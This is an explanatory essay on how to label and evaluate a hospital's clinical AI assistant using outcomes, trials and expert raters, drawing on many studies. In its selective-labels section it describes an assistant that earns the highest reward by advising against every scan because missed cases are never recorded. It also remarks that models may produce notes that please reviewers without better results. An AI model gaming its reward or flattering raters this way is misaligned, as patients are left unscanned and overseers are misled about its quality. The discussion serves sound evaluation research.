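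Online advertisers ran into the delay problem early. They want to predict conversions, which are clicks that lead to a purchase or another action the advertiser wants, but a purchase can come up to a month after the ad. If engineers label every click without a purchase as a failure, they mislabel people who haven't bought yet. Waiting a month avoids this but means training on old behavior. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of conversions came on the first day and the rest came over a long period.

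Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) treats a missing purchase as undecided. The method trains two models together. One estimates p, the chance that a click ever leads to a purchase. The other estimates how long buyers take, assuming that a fixed share λ of the remaining buyers buys per day. The chance of seeing no purchase after t days is then

1 − p + p × e^(−λt)

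where 1 − p covers the people who will never buy and the last term covers those who will buy later. Training looks for the values of p and λ that best explain both the purchases and the gaps. Engineers then keep the first model and discard the second, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains.

The hospital could treat return visits the same way. Suppose 10% of patients eventually come back with the same complaint, after ten days on average. By day ten, only 6.3% would have returned. The model gives each patient who hasn't returned by then a 3.9% chance of returning later, and that chance falls to about 0.6% by day thirty. The hospital can therefore start training on day ten without assuming that everyone who hasn't returned has recovered.

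The assumption that the same share of remaining buyers convert each day doesn't fit the Criteo data. With 58.7% of conversions on day one, 99.8% would arrive within a week. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, estimated the shape of the delay from the data instead and predicted real conversions better. A hospital would probably need this flexibility, because return visits bunch around scheduled appointments. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, kept the ordinary model and reweighted its training examples to make up for the missing conversions. This also beat the existing method, on stored data and in live use.

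All these methods need some cases that have run their full course. A hospital with one year of records can't use them to learn how long cancers take to recur over five years.

### Early signs of a distant result

When the outcome is years away, the hospital can predict it from short-term results. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a method for this called the surrogate index. Analysts first use old records to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term results. They then run a short experiment, measure the same short-term results in each group and compare the predicted outcomes.

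Suppose old records show that 4% of patients whose fever has gone by day three are in the hospital a month later, compared with 20% of the others. The hospital randomly assigns clinicians to the old or new assistant, and the share of patients without a fever on day three is 70% with the old one and 80% with the new one. The predicted share of patients in the hospital a month later is then 8.8% with the old assistant and 7.2% with the new one, and the hospital has this estimate in three days instead of thirty.

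*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The experiment must assign the treatment fairly, the link between early signs and the outcome must be the same in the old records and the new experiment, and once we know the early signs, knowing the treatment must not help us predict the outcome. The last assumption, called surrogacy, is most likely to fail. If the new assistant simply recommends more fever-reducing drugs, more patients will have a normal temperature on day three, and the index would show a benefit even though just as many patients will be in the hospital a month later.

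Surrogacy can also fail when a hidden cause affects both the early sign and the outcome. Stronger patients lose their fever sooner and stay out of the hospital anyway, so the old records exaggerate the benefit of lowering a fever. In the worst case, a change improves the early sign but worsens the outcome, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox.

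The index has nevertheless done well in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared its estimates with customers' actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two were indistinguishable. By contrast, targeting customers by their raw revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

### What Spotify and Netflix learned

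Spotify rewards its podcast recommender for listening over two months. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, report that this substantially improved long-term results in A/B tests. The system scores a show as

chance that the user tries it × expected days of listening in the next 60 days

A show that 10% of users try and play on two days scores 0.2. A show that only 4% try but play on ten days scores 0.4, so it ranks higher. A system that rewarded clicks would rank the first show higher.

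But the system could learn nothing specific about a new show for 60 days. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates the estimate every day as listening data comes in. In simulations with real listening records, it did almost as well as a hypothetical system that had all 60 days of data immediately. A system that learned only from whether users came back the next day kept making poor recommendations. Spotify tested the daily updates on hundreds of millions of users over two months and then adopted them for its podcast recommendations.

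The method needs past shows with complete histories to learn how early listening relates to later listening. When Zhang and colleagues withheld that knowledge, the daily updates did no better than waiting. A hospital would likewise need records of finished cases before early signs could help.

Netflix uses a related approach in *GenRec* (2026), a recommender built on a language model. Long-term measures are noisy and arrive late, so separate reward models estimate how strongly each kind of short-term engagement is associated with long-term satisfaction. Training then gives more weight to the kinds with stronger associations. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) reports that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of 200 Netflix A/B tests. That is encouraging, but two months isn't very long, and the two decisions will easily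 agree when a test shows no clear effect at either date.

The 95% figure appears in Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. Unfortunately for the hospital, one of the exceptions was changes to the quality of content. Several platforms have seen such reversals:

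| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time on the site fell | After a year, it was higher than in the control group |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | After three months, it was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking for some users | Impressions were up about 0.4% after a month | After two years, those users were less active |

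Making an assistant correct its users' false beliefs also changes its quality, so usage data from the first weeks could be misleading. Sigerson and colleagues add that a good proxy can fail once a company starts to optimize it. If activity on day seven predicts activity on day sixty, a team can raise day-seven activity by sending everyone a notification that day, with no effect on day-sixty activity. They conclude that validating a proxy requires at least a few long experiments.

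### Patients nobody followed up

Waiting for an outcome doesn't help if nobody looks for it. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem and studied it in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if the judge releases them. Similarly, a hospital scan shows whether a patient was ill only if someone orders it.

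Suppose the assistant advises against a scan for 900 of 1,000 patients, and 27 of them (3%) are ill. If nobody follows up with the 900, the record contains no missed cases and the advice looks perfect. An assistant trained on this record can earn the highest reward by advising against every scan, because advice to scan sometimes proves unnecessary, while advice not to scan is never recorded as wrong.

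The direct remedy is to follow up some of the 900 at random. If the hospital follows up 90 patients, it should expect 2.7 cases and has about a 6% chance of finding none. Even if it found none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.3%. Following up 180 patients reduces the chance of finding none to less than half a percent. When an untreated illness soon becomes obvious, a phone call and a check of later records may be enough, without a scan.

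Lakkaraju and colleagues also found a way to use existing decisions. Suppose two physicians each see 1,000 similar patients, and one orders 300 scans while the other orders 100. The assistant then picks the 100 riskiest of the first physician's 300 scanned patients. If 40 of those 100 were ill, compared with 30 of the 100 the second physician scanned, the assistant chose better with the same number of scans. The comparison is valid only if the physicians see similar patients, and it doesn't cover patients whom neither would scan.

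*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling that gap with the experts' judgment. Where physicians consistently make the same decision, the method treats it as correct and adds the missing label. This is reasonable for a healthy 20-year-old with a bruise, but it would copy any mistake the physicians share.

Physicians do share some errors. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained an algorithm to predict heart attacks in emergency patients and compared the predicted risk with physicians' decisions about whom to test. Physicians tested many low-risk patients who didn't benefit. They also failed to test high-risk patients, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died. The researchers could use those later events to check the decisions not to test, because a heart attack tends to enter the record whether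 or not anyone tested for it.

The physicians might still have had good reasons that weren't in the algorithm's data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared shifts when physicians happened to test more patients with shifts when they tested fewer, and this natural experiment confirmed both kinds of error. They suggest that physicians use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. If so, agreement between physicians is poor evidence about a patient whose heart attack causes no chest pain.

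### Testing everyone in Nigeria

Few studies of AI advice have measured outcomes for patients whom nobody chose to test. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did so at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For 660 patient visits, health workers wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently. Afterward, the research team offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients who had relevant symptoms and belonged to a group for which the test made sense, regardless of what the plans had recommended.

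The extra tests showed that about 10.9% of the patients eligible for the anemia test had an abnormal result. The tests that physicians ordered themselves would have missed more than nine in ten of these patients, so ordinary records would have made almost any advice on anemia look safe.

The model's comments led health workers to skip some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add urine and blood tests that were negative. The comments barely reduced missed cases, from 10.0% to 9.8% of patients for anemia and from 3.7% to 3.4% for urinary infections. Approval would have been a very poor substitute for these test results, because the health workers said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported an error by the model in only 0.5%.

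### Good decisions that end badly

Even when every outcome is known, outcomes can mislead people about the quality of a single decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their outcomes. Although the students knew everything the decision-maker had known, they rated the same decision as better thought out when it ended well. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 and again found outcome bias.

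Hospital reviewers should therefore judge an answer before they learn what happened to the patient. The same bias can distort ratings given with hindsight, such as those from the shopping experiments.

Automatic labels avoid this psychological bias but are still noisy. Suppose 92% of patients do well on treatment A and 85% on treatment B. If the hospital labels advice by what happened to each patient, it will mark the better advice wrong 8% of the time and the worse advice right 85% of the time. If it compares pairs of patients, one on each treatment, B will look better in about a third of the pairs whose outcomes differ. Averaging over many patients solves this problem, but the hospital needs about 320 patients on each treatment for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

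The Brier score already allows for chance when the assistant gives a probability. Scoring is harder when the assistant recommends an action, because the result of the alternative is rarely known.

Bad advice can also be followed by a good outcome. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports on a tool used in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of those recommendations reached the clinicians' final notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that a follow-up review found no patient was harmed as a result. Labels based on outcomes would therefore have marked all 67 as acceptable. But if each had a 1% chance of seriously harming the patient, there was about an even chance that none of the 67 patients would be seriously harmed. For rare, serious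 dangers, an expert's judgment of the advice is more informative than a few dozen outcomes.

### When advice changes its own outcome

Unlike the forecasting models trained on public events, the hospital's assistant can affect the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it correctly warns that a group of patients has a 30% risk of readmission. Nurses call these patients at home, and only 15% return, so the assistant's estimate looks too high. After retraining on these outcomes, it puts the risk at 15%, so the nurses stop calling and 30% of the patients return.

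Advice can also influence the outcome used to judge it. If the assistant says a frail patient wouldn't survive an operation, so the surgeon doesn't operate, the patient may die of the untreated disease. The death then seems to support the assistant's prediction, though nobody knows whether the patient would have survived the operation.

The hospital can avoid both problems by having the assistant record forecasts that nobody sees. Abaluck and colleagues did something similar by keeping the model's comments out of patients' treatment. The hospital can use unseen forecasts to test whether the assistant predicts well, but not whether its advice helps.

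The hospital needs a randomized comparison to separate the forecast's accuracy from the warning's effect. Suppose it shows the readmission warning for 1,000 randomly chosen high-risk patients and hides it for another 1,000. If 150 return in the first group and 300 in the second, the 30% forecast was right for patients whose warning was hidden, and showing the warning prevented about 150 readmissions. The comparison measures the average effect for these patients, but it can't identify which of them the warning helped, because each patient's outcome was observed either with the warning or without it. The result can therefore serve as a label for the policy of showing the warning, but not for any single answer.

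### Trials that followed patients home

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, show how demanding this is in practice. Both tested AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and gives a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

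Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. When staff called patients later, 3.8% of that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every clinician who answered the survey said the tool had improved their care.

The clinicians also learned from the assistant. The share of their visits that initially triggered a red signal fell from 45% to 35% during the study. This learning is good for patients, but a hospital that tests the assistant by switching it on and off for the same clinicians could underestimate its effect, because clinicians who have learned from it will also treat patients differently when it is off.

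*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problem by randomizing clinicians instead of patients. Between April and July 2025, the trial assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who didn't know the assignment called the patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians then judged each reported problem without seeing the tool's output, and a third decided if they couldn't agree. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death.

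Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference, which is a good reason not to give either figure much weight.

The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting a drop of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take about 32,000 patients. Simulations suggested that detecting a difference in deaths and hospital stays, which are rarer, would take more than 100,000. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a general trade-off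 between how much an outcome matters and how easily researchers can trace it to the model, since the most important outcomes, such as death, have many other causes.

A hospital comparing two versions of its assistant needs far fewer patients if it randomizes only the cases where the versions disagree. Suppose they give different advice for 5% of patients, and the better advice cuts those patients' failure rate from 10% to 5%. If the failure rate across all patients is 2%, it falls only to 1.75%, and a trial that randomizes everyone would need about 92,000 patients to detect the difference. If the hospital instead runs both versions on every question and randomizes only the disputed cases, it needs about 860 of those cases, which would take about 17,000 patients to find.

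### Better notes without better results

In both the trial and the Nigerian study, the clinicians' work looked better in the written records than in the patients' results. In the trial, reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. In Nigeria, academic physicians read the notes of 59 selected patients, and the share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after the model's comments. But the physicians who had examined the same patients saw no significant improvement.

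Language models may simply help people write notes that impress reviewers. If so, a panel that reads only the record could reward good writing, much as users reward pleasing answers. The laboratory results from Nigeria support this, because the revised plans missed almost as many cases as before.

Short-term outcomes may also miss real benefits. Abaluck and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the academic physicians expected to gain more from the extra care that the model recommended. Treatment for high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, which neither a malaria test nor a phone call on day 14 can detect. The on-site physicians may also have had good reason for doubt, since they had met the patients and could judge who was likely to follow the treatment. These studies didn't follow patients long enough to settle the disagreement.

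### Which outcomes make good labels

An outcome makes a good label when it arrives in time for the hospital to use it, the hospital observes it for everyone or for a known random share, and the answer affects it strongly enough to distinguish the effect from chance. The advice must also not change the outcome, unless the hospital randomizes. Few clinical questions meet all these conditions, so the use of outcomes has to vary with the question.

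| Question for the assistant | Main difficulty | How to use the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What will tomorrow's blood test show? | Staff may treat the patient in response to the forecast | Score each forecast, and hide it until the result is in |
| Is this lump cancer? | Only some patients have a biopsy | Score the forecasts, and follow up a random sample of the other patients |
| Will this patient be readmitted? | Staff act on the warning | Hide the warning for a random group |
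| Should this patient with bronchitis take an antibiotic? | Most patients recover either way | Compare large randomized groups, and label single answers by expert review |

Programmers can run the same automated tests on the code that each new version of a model writes. Similarly, a hospital can test each version's forecasts on old cases by showing it the record as it stood at the time and scoring its answer against the known result. The hospital can't score advice this way if it differs from what the physician did, because nobody observed what that advice would have led to.

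## Is disagreement between professionals error or a difference of principle?

When no outcome can show whether advice was good, the hospital has to rely on its experts, who often disagree. If one of them has made a mistake, a second look or a discussion may correct it. But if they want different things from an answer, a panel can only choose between their views, and labeling the losing view "wrong" would teach the assistant a preference as if it were a fact. The hospital needs to know which kind of disagreement it has before it sends disputed answers to a reviewer or a panel.

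### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The best-documented case for differences of principle comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and practicing together. They then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written it.

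The professionals agreed poorly on all eight measures. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI) to 0.30 for active listening. For boundaries, only about 9% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. Scores were furthest apart on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicide or self-harm, and closest on ADHD. For suicidal thoughts, a score was on average 0.60 points from the middle of the three scores, compared with 0.46 for ADHD.

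In interviews afterward, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, because someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and never try again. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot has no access to. C therefore gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Expert A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4 for boundaries.

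### The case against averaging

Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives 3, a score that matches neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues therefore argue that averaging is a policy choice, although developers usually treat it as neutral arithmetic. A strict standard for boundaries may drive away people who have no other support, while a loose one may lead users to mistake a chatbot for a therapist. Averaging the scores sets a balance between these risks that no one deliberately chose.

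They also doubt that an adjudication panel would help. The psychiatrists had already practiced together and understood the scales, so to agree, one of them would have to give up a defensible view of good care. A longer discussion might produce agreement only because people conform. Discussion also makes sense only if there is a right answer to find, and Expert B didn't think there was: "There's no blood test for a good response."

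### What three raters cannot show

The study can't establish that the disagreement is irreducible, and Jafari and colleagues call it an existence proof that others need to replicate. They chose the three psychiatrists for their different backgrounds, but one person per approach is too few to separate a school of thought from personal habit. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so the study can't measure how much of the disagreement came from carelessness. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists' explanations may be neater than the reasoning that produced their scores.

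The replies were also single messages with no history. Expert B had to imagine who was receiving each one, and pointed out that a colleague might imagine someone else. Two psychiatrists who disagree because they pictured different patients might agree if they knew more about the patient.

The statistics exaggerate the conflict. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that works for any number of raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It can be negative when raters differ only in strictness. If three raters gave every reply a 4, a 3 and a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although they would never disagree about which reply was better. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.20 for boundaries to mean that when one rater scored high, others scored low, but steady differences in strictness could also explain it. A hospital can remove such differences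 by measuring each rater's scores against that rater's own average, or by asking raters which of two answers is better. Neither method works for pass-or-fail labels, because the result depends on how strict the rater is.

Jafari and colleagues also interpret the harm scores inconsistently. They describe 5 as the best score for every quality, but take C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm to mean that C saw the most danger. If 5 did mean best, C saw the least danger of the three, and their account of C as consistently demanding doesn't hold for safety.

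The best counterevidence is that clinicians can evidently agree when they rate how safely chatbots handle suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI-played users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, using a form with 30 specific items. Alpha was 0.77, and any two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. In an earlier round, described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), they had matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the aspect. Both the rubric and the conversations changed between the rounds, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rubric.

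However, the clinicians may have agreed only on how to apply the rubric. The rubric already settles the question that divided A and C, because a chatbot that never reminds the user of its limits can't get the top rating for boundaries. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric. Even so, in their most common kind of disagreement, one clinician rated the chatbot's behavior as best practice and another saw a high potential for harm.

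### Tasks with firmer answers

Physicians agree more when they score answers against a known diagnosis or a detailed rubric. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' scores of answers written by clinicians and AI models, and compared the scores for each answer that at least two physicians had rated.

| What the physicians scored | Agreement | Weighted kappa |
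|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of emergency patients | 88% | 0.66 |
| Diagnoses in difficult published cases | 92% | 0.68 |
| Written consultation notes | 77% | 0.83 |
| Decisions about managing a patient | 95% | 0.90 |
| Diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point rubric | 67% | 0.92 |

The task with the lowest percentage agreement has the highest kappa. For the two diagnosis tasks, scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a scale that ends at 5. The other tasks had a much stricter cutoff of 10% of the maximum, or 1.9 points on the 19-point rubric. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on such a cutoff. It behaves much like the ICC, and all five values are far above the psychiatrists' 0.09 to 0.30. Physicians agreed closely even about managing patients, which takes as much judgment as almost anything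 in medicine, once each question had its own rubric.

Two panels of experts can still score the same answers differently. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had pairs of specialists review 300 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg and score one AI model's diagnosis of each. A second panel then rescored 30 of the answers. Agreement between the panels, measured by kappa, was 0.41 for the diagnosis, 0.32 for patient safety, 0.31 for clinical reasoning and only 0.15 for the list of alternative diagnoses.

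The second panel saw the first panel's conclusions and the model's answer but not the patient's record, so it may have lacked facts that the first panel had used. A jury of three AI models, which didn't see the record either, matched the first panel slightly better than the second panel did, so missing information probably doesn't fully explain the panels' disagreement. With 30 answers, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

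### How to tell the causes apart

Asking experts to rate some answers twice shows how much of their disagreement is inconsistency. The hospital would mix in answers that a physician had rated a few weeks earlier and count how often the verdict changed. Two physicians with identical views would disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with their own earlier verdicts. If they disagree more often than that, they hold different views on some answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, the share of such answers is

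s = (D − d) / (1 − 2d)

where D is how often the two physicians disagree and d is how often each reverses their own verdict. If they disagree on 22% of answers and each reverses 10%, they hold different views on 0.12/0.8, or 15%.

Experts can disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed months before. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of samples with atypia, which means abnormal cells that aren't cancer. In a separate study, agreement among pathologists on atypia was 48%. If pathologists agree with one another about atypia almost as often as with themselves, differences of principle can't explain much of their disagreement.

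Inconsistency is also common when people judge text. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts who sorted the same sentences twice chose the same category 71% to 90% of the time, and mostly changed their minds about sentences that fit several categories. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers three days apart and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their strong preferences more often (74%) than their slight ones (59%), which is a good reason to ask raters how sure they are. Dismissing careless raters wouldn't solve the problem, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied gradually from one annotator to the next, with no separate group of bad ones.

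Adding context to a question is one way to test whether professionals disagree because information is missing. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether answers met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Other physicians had marked some of the questions as lacking context or ambiguously worded, and others as medically uncertain even with full information.

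| Type of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself uncertain | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Real medical uncertainty didn't affect how often physicians disagreed, perhaps because they can agree that an answer should admit it. Missing context doubled the rate of disagreement, which is encouraging for a hospital because it can show its reviewers the record. But the type of question explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better context would not resolve most disputes. How strict each physician was overall explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, unlike in the psychiatrists' study. Most of the rest was specific to the case, and since no physician saw a case twice, Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell how much of it was carelessness and how much was a lasting difference in judgment.

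Experts' stated reasons help with the disagreements that remain. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied experts who classified stages of sleep from recordings and then discussed their disagreements in a structured way (*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*). According to the University of Waterloo's summary, the study covered 36 experts and 4,543 cases. The experts' backgrounds, the quality of the data and the clarity of the guidelines all affected whether the experts disagreed at first and whether discussion resolved the disagreement.

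A hospital could ask each expert for the main reason behind a verdict and for one fact that would change it. The answers should separate four causes:

| Cause | Same expert rates again | With the full record | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careless error** | Verdict often changes | Little effect | The expert withdraws the verdict |
| **Missing information** | Verdict may stay the same | Disagreement shrinks | The experts assumed different facts about the patient |
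| **Mistaken belief** | Verdict stays the same | Little effect | One reason conflicts with the evidence |
| **Difference of principle** | Verdict stays the same | Little effect | The experts accept the same facts but weigh them differently |

Consistency alone doesn't make a view a principle. The physician who believes that bronchitis needs an antibiotic will say so every time, but his reason is a claim about what antibiotics do, which clinical trials can test. Experts A and C, by contrast, could both see whether a reply reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, but disagreed about whether it needed to.

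### Mistakes that everyone shares

All these methods start from a disagreement, and some wrong answers never cause one. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers fool every rater, and each rater independently misjudges 10% of the rest. Two raters disagree on 0.95 × 18%, or 17%, of answers, and none of these are among the 5%. A majority of three raters is wrong on

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.077

or 7.7% of answers, compared with 2.8% if no answers fooled everyone. Adding more raters can never bring the figure below 5%.

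The two raters agree on 83% of answers. About seven in every hundred of these agreed answers are wrong, and six of those seven look correct to any physician with the raters' training. A third such physician rechecking a random sample of agreed answers would therefore miss the same errors. To catch them, the hospital needs to check the sample against another kind of evidence, such as a guideline, a test result or the judgment of a specialist from a different field.

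*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm with graders from Thailand's national screening program for diabetic retinopathy on about 25,000 photographs of the retina. When the grader and the algorithm disagreed about whether there was disease that needed a referral, international retina specialists adjudicated the photograph. When the grader and the algorithm agreed, their grade generally became the reference standard without adjudication, so a mistake they both made could be counted as correct.

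The team then sent the specialists a random 5% of the cases where the grader and the algorithm had agreed. The specialists confirmed 96.2% of the shared verdicts on retinopathy and 87.5% of those on macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina. The team used these rates to estimate what the specialists would have found if they had reviewed every case.

| Share of disease detected | Shared grades accepted | After adjustment |
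|---|---|---|
| **Retinopathy, graders** | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| **Retinopathy, algorithm** | 96.8% | 86.2% |
| **Macular edema, graders** | 62.0% | 49.1% |
| **Macular edema, algorithm** | 95.3% | 87.5% |

An error rate of 3.8% among the shared retinopathy grades raised the algorithm's estimated share of missed disease from 3.2% to 13.8%. The effect is large because most patients don't have the disease. Suppose an algorithm finds 97 of the 100 known cases in 1,000 photographs, but 20 more cases are among the photographs that both it and the grader called healthy. The algorithm has found 97 of 120 cases, or 81%. A hospital assistant that is usually right has the same problem, because a few shared mistakes may make up a large part of its errors.

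The adjustment barely changed the algorithm's lead over the graders in detecting retinopathy, which went from 23 percentage points to 25. Labels that contain shared mistakes may therefore still show which of two systems is better, while making both look safer than they are. That won't hold for a version of the assistant that has learned to repeat its raters' errors.

Members of a panel can share mistakes too. In Johannesburg, Bassett and colleagues gave more senior panels the 20 cases, out of 300, in which the AI models had disagreed most with the specialists' agreed diagnosis. The senior panels saw both diagnoses, and their verdicts suggested that the models had done better than the first specialists. Because these cases were selected for disagreement, they don't show how often panels are wrong, but comparing a panel with something that makes different mistakes is a good way to find the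 panel's errors.

### What to do with a dispute of principle

Once the hospital has ruled out carelessness, missing facts and mistaken beliefs, it can keep everyone's labels instead of merging them. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start, so that each rating can be linked to an approach. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping every label also makes it possible to distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. But the method needs enough raters, and 94% of the cases they studied had only two. A one-to-one split is weak evidence of how the profession is divided.

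The minority's view can almost disappear from the assistant's answers even when nobody averages or deletes a label. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists prefer replies with an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI. A reward model trained on every individual vote learns this split accurately, but optimization magnifies it, as in the bronchitis example. If the old assistant included the reminder half the time, the new one includes it 98% of the time at an optimization strength of β = 10.

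Separate labels are more useful for testing. Buckley and colleagues trained an AI judge to imitate physicians' scoring, using examples from as few as two cases per task. The judge reproduces the preferences and biases of the panel it learned from, so researchers could swap one panel's preferences for another's. A hospital could train one judge on raters like A and another on raters like C. If both judges score the new version of the assistant higher than the old one, the hospital can release it without resolving the dispute.

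Training usually requires someone to choose between conflicting views. The hospital can write down how the assistant should behave and ask raters whether an answer follows that policy, regardless of their own preferences. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) proposes such a guide for mental health, specifying when raters should favor a reply that challenges a user's distorted account over one that affirms it. Developers would publish the guide, report how closely raters agreed using it, and compare the model's behavior before and after training. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a large effort of this kind. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that responses falling short of its desired behavior became 65% to 80% less common.

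That figure measures how well the model follows OpenAI's policy, and a model can follow a bad policy perfectly. Raters can also agree on how to apply a rule that is itself wrong. But someone is responsible for a written policy, and critics can read it and argue for changes, which they can't do with an average. Jafari and colleagues add that patients, caregivers and community health workers may want different things from an AI than psychiatrists do, so the hospital should involve them in writing the policy. A policy is also easier to write for a tool with one purpose, such as a crisis line, than for a general chatbot whose next user may be curious or in danger.

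The assistant can also show the user both views. This suits expert users better than the public, because a physician deciding whether to recommend surgery for a frail patient can weigh a longer life against months of recovery, and can ask what the patient wants. The answer should say what the experts agree on, where they disagree, and which facts about the patient would favor each side. It has to be short because clinicians read quickly. Someone in a suicidal crisis shouldn't have to choose between two schools of psychiatry, so the hospital needs a policy for those cases. The assistant also shouldn't present two sides on antibiotics for an otherwise healthy adult with acute bronchitis, because the case for prescribing them rests on a mistaken belief.

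## Will raters report what they believe?

Panels and written policies help only if the experts report what they think. A physician may recognize a wrong answer and still approve it, because her department head championed the assistant or because a thumbs-up takes less time than explaining the error. Professional forecasters have worked under similar pressures for decades, and their record shows how much rewards can affect what people report.

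### Forecasters who gain from bias

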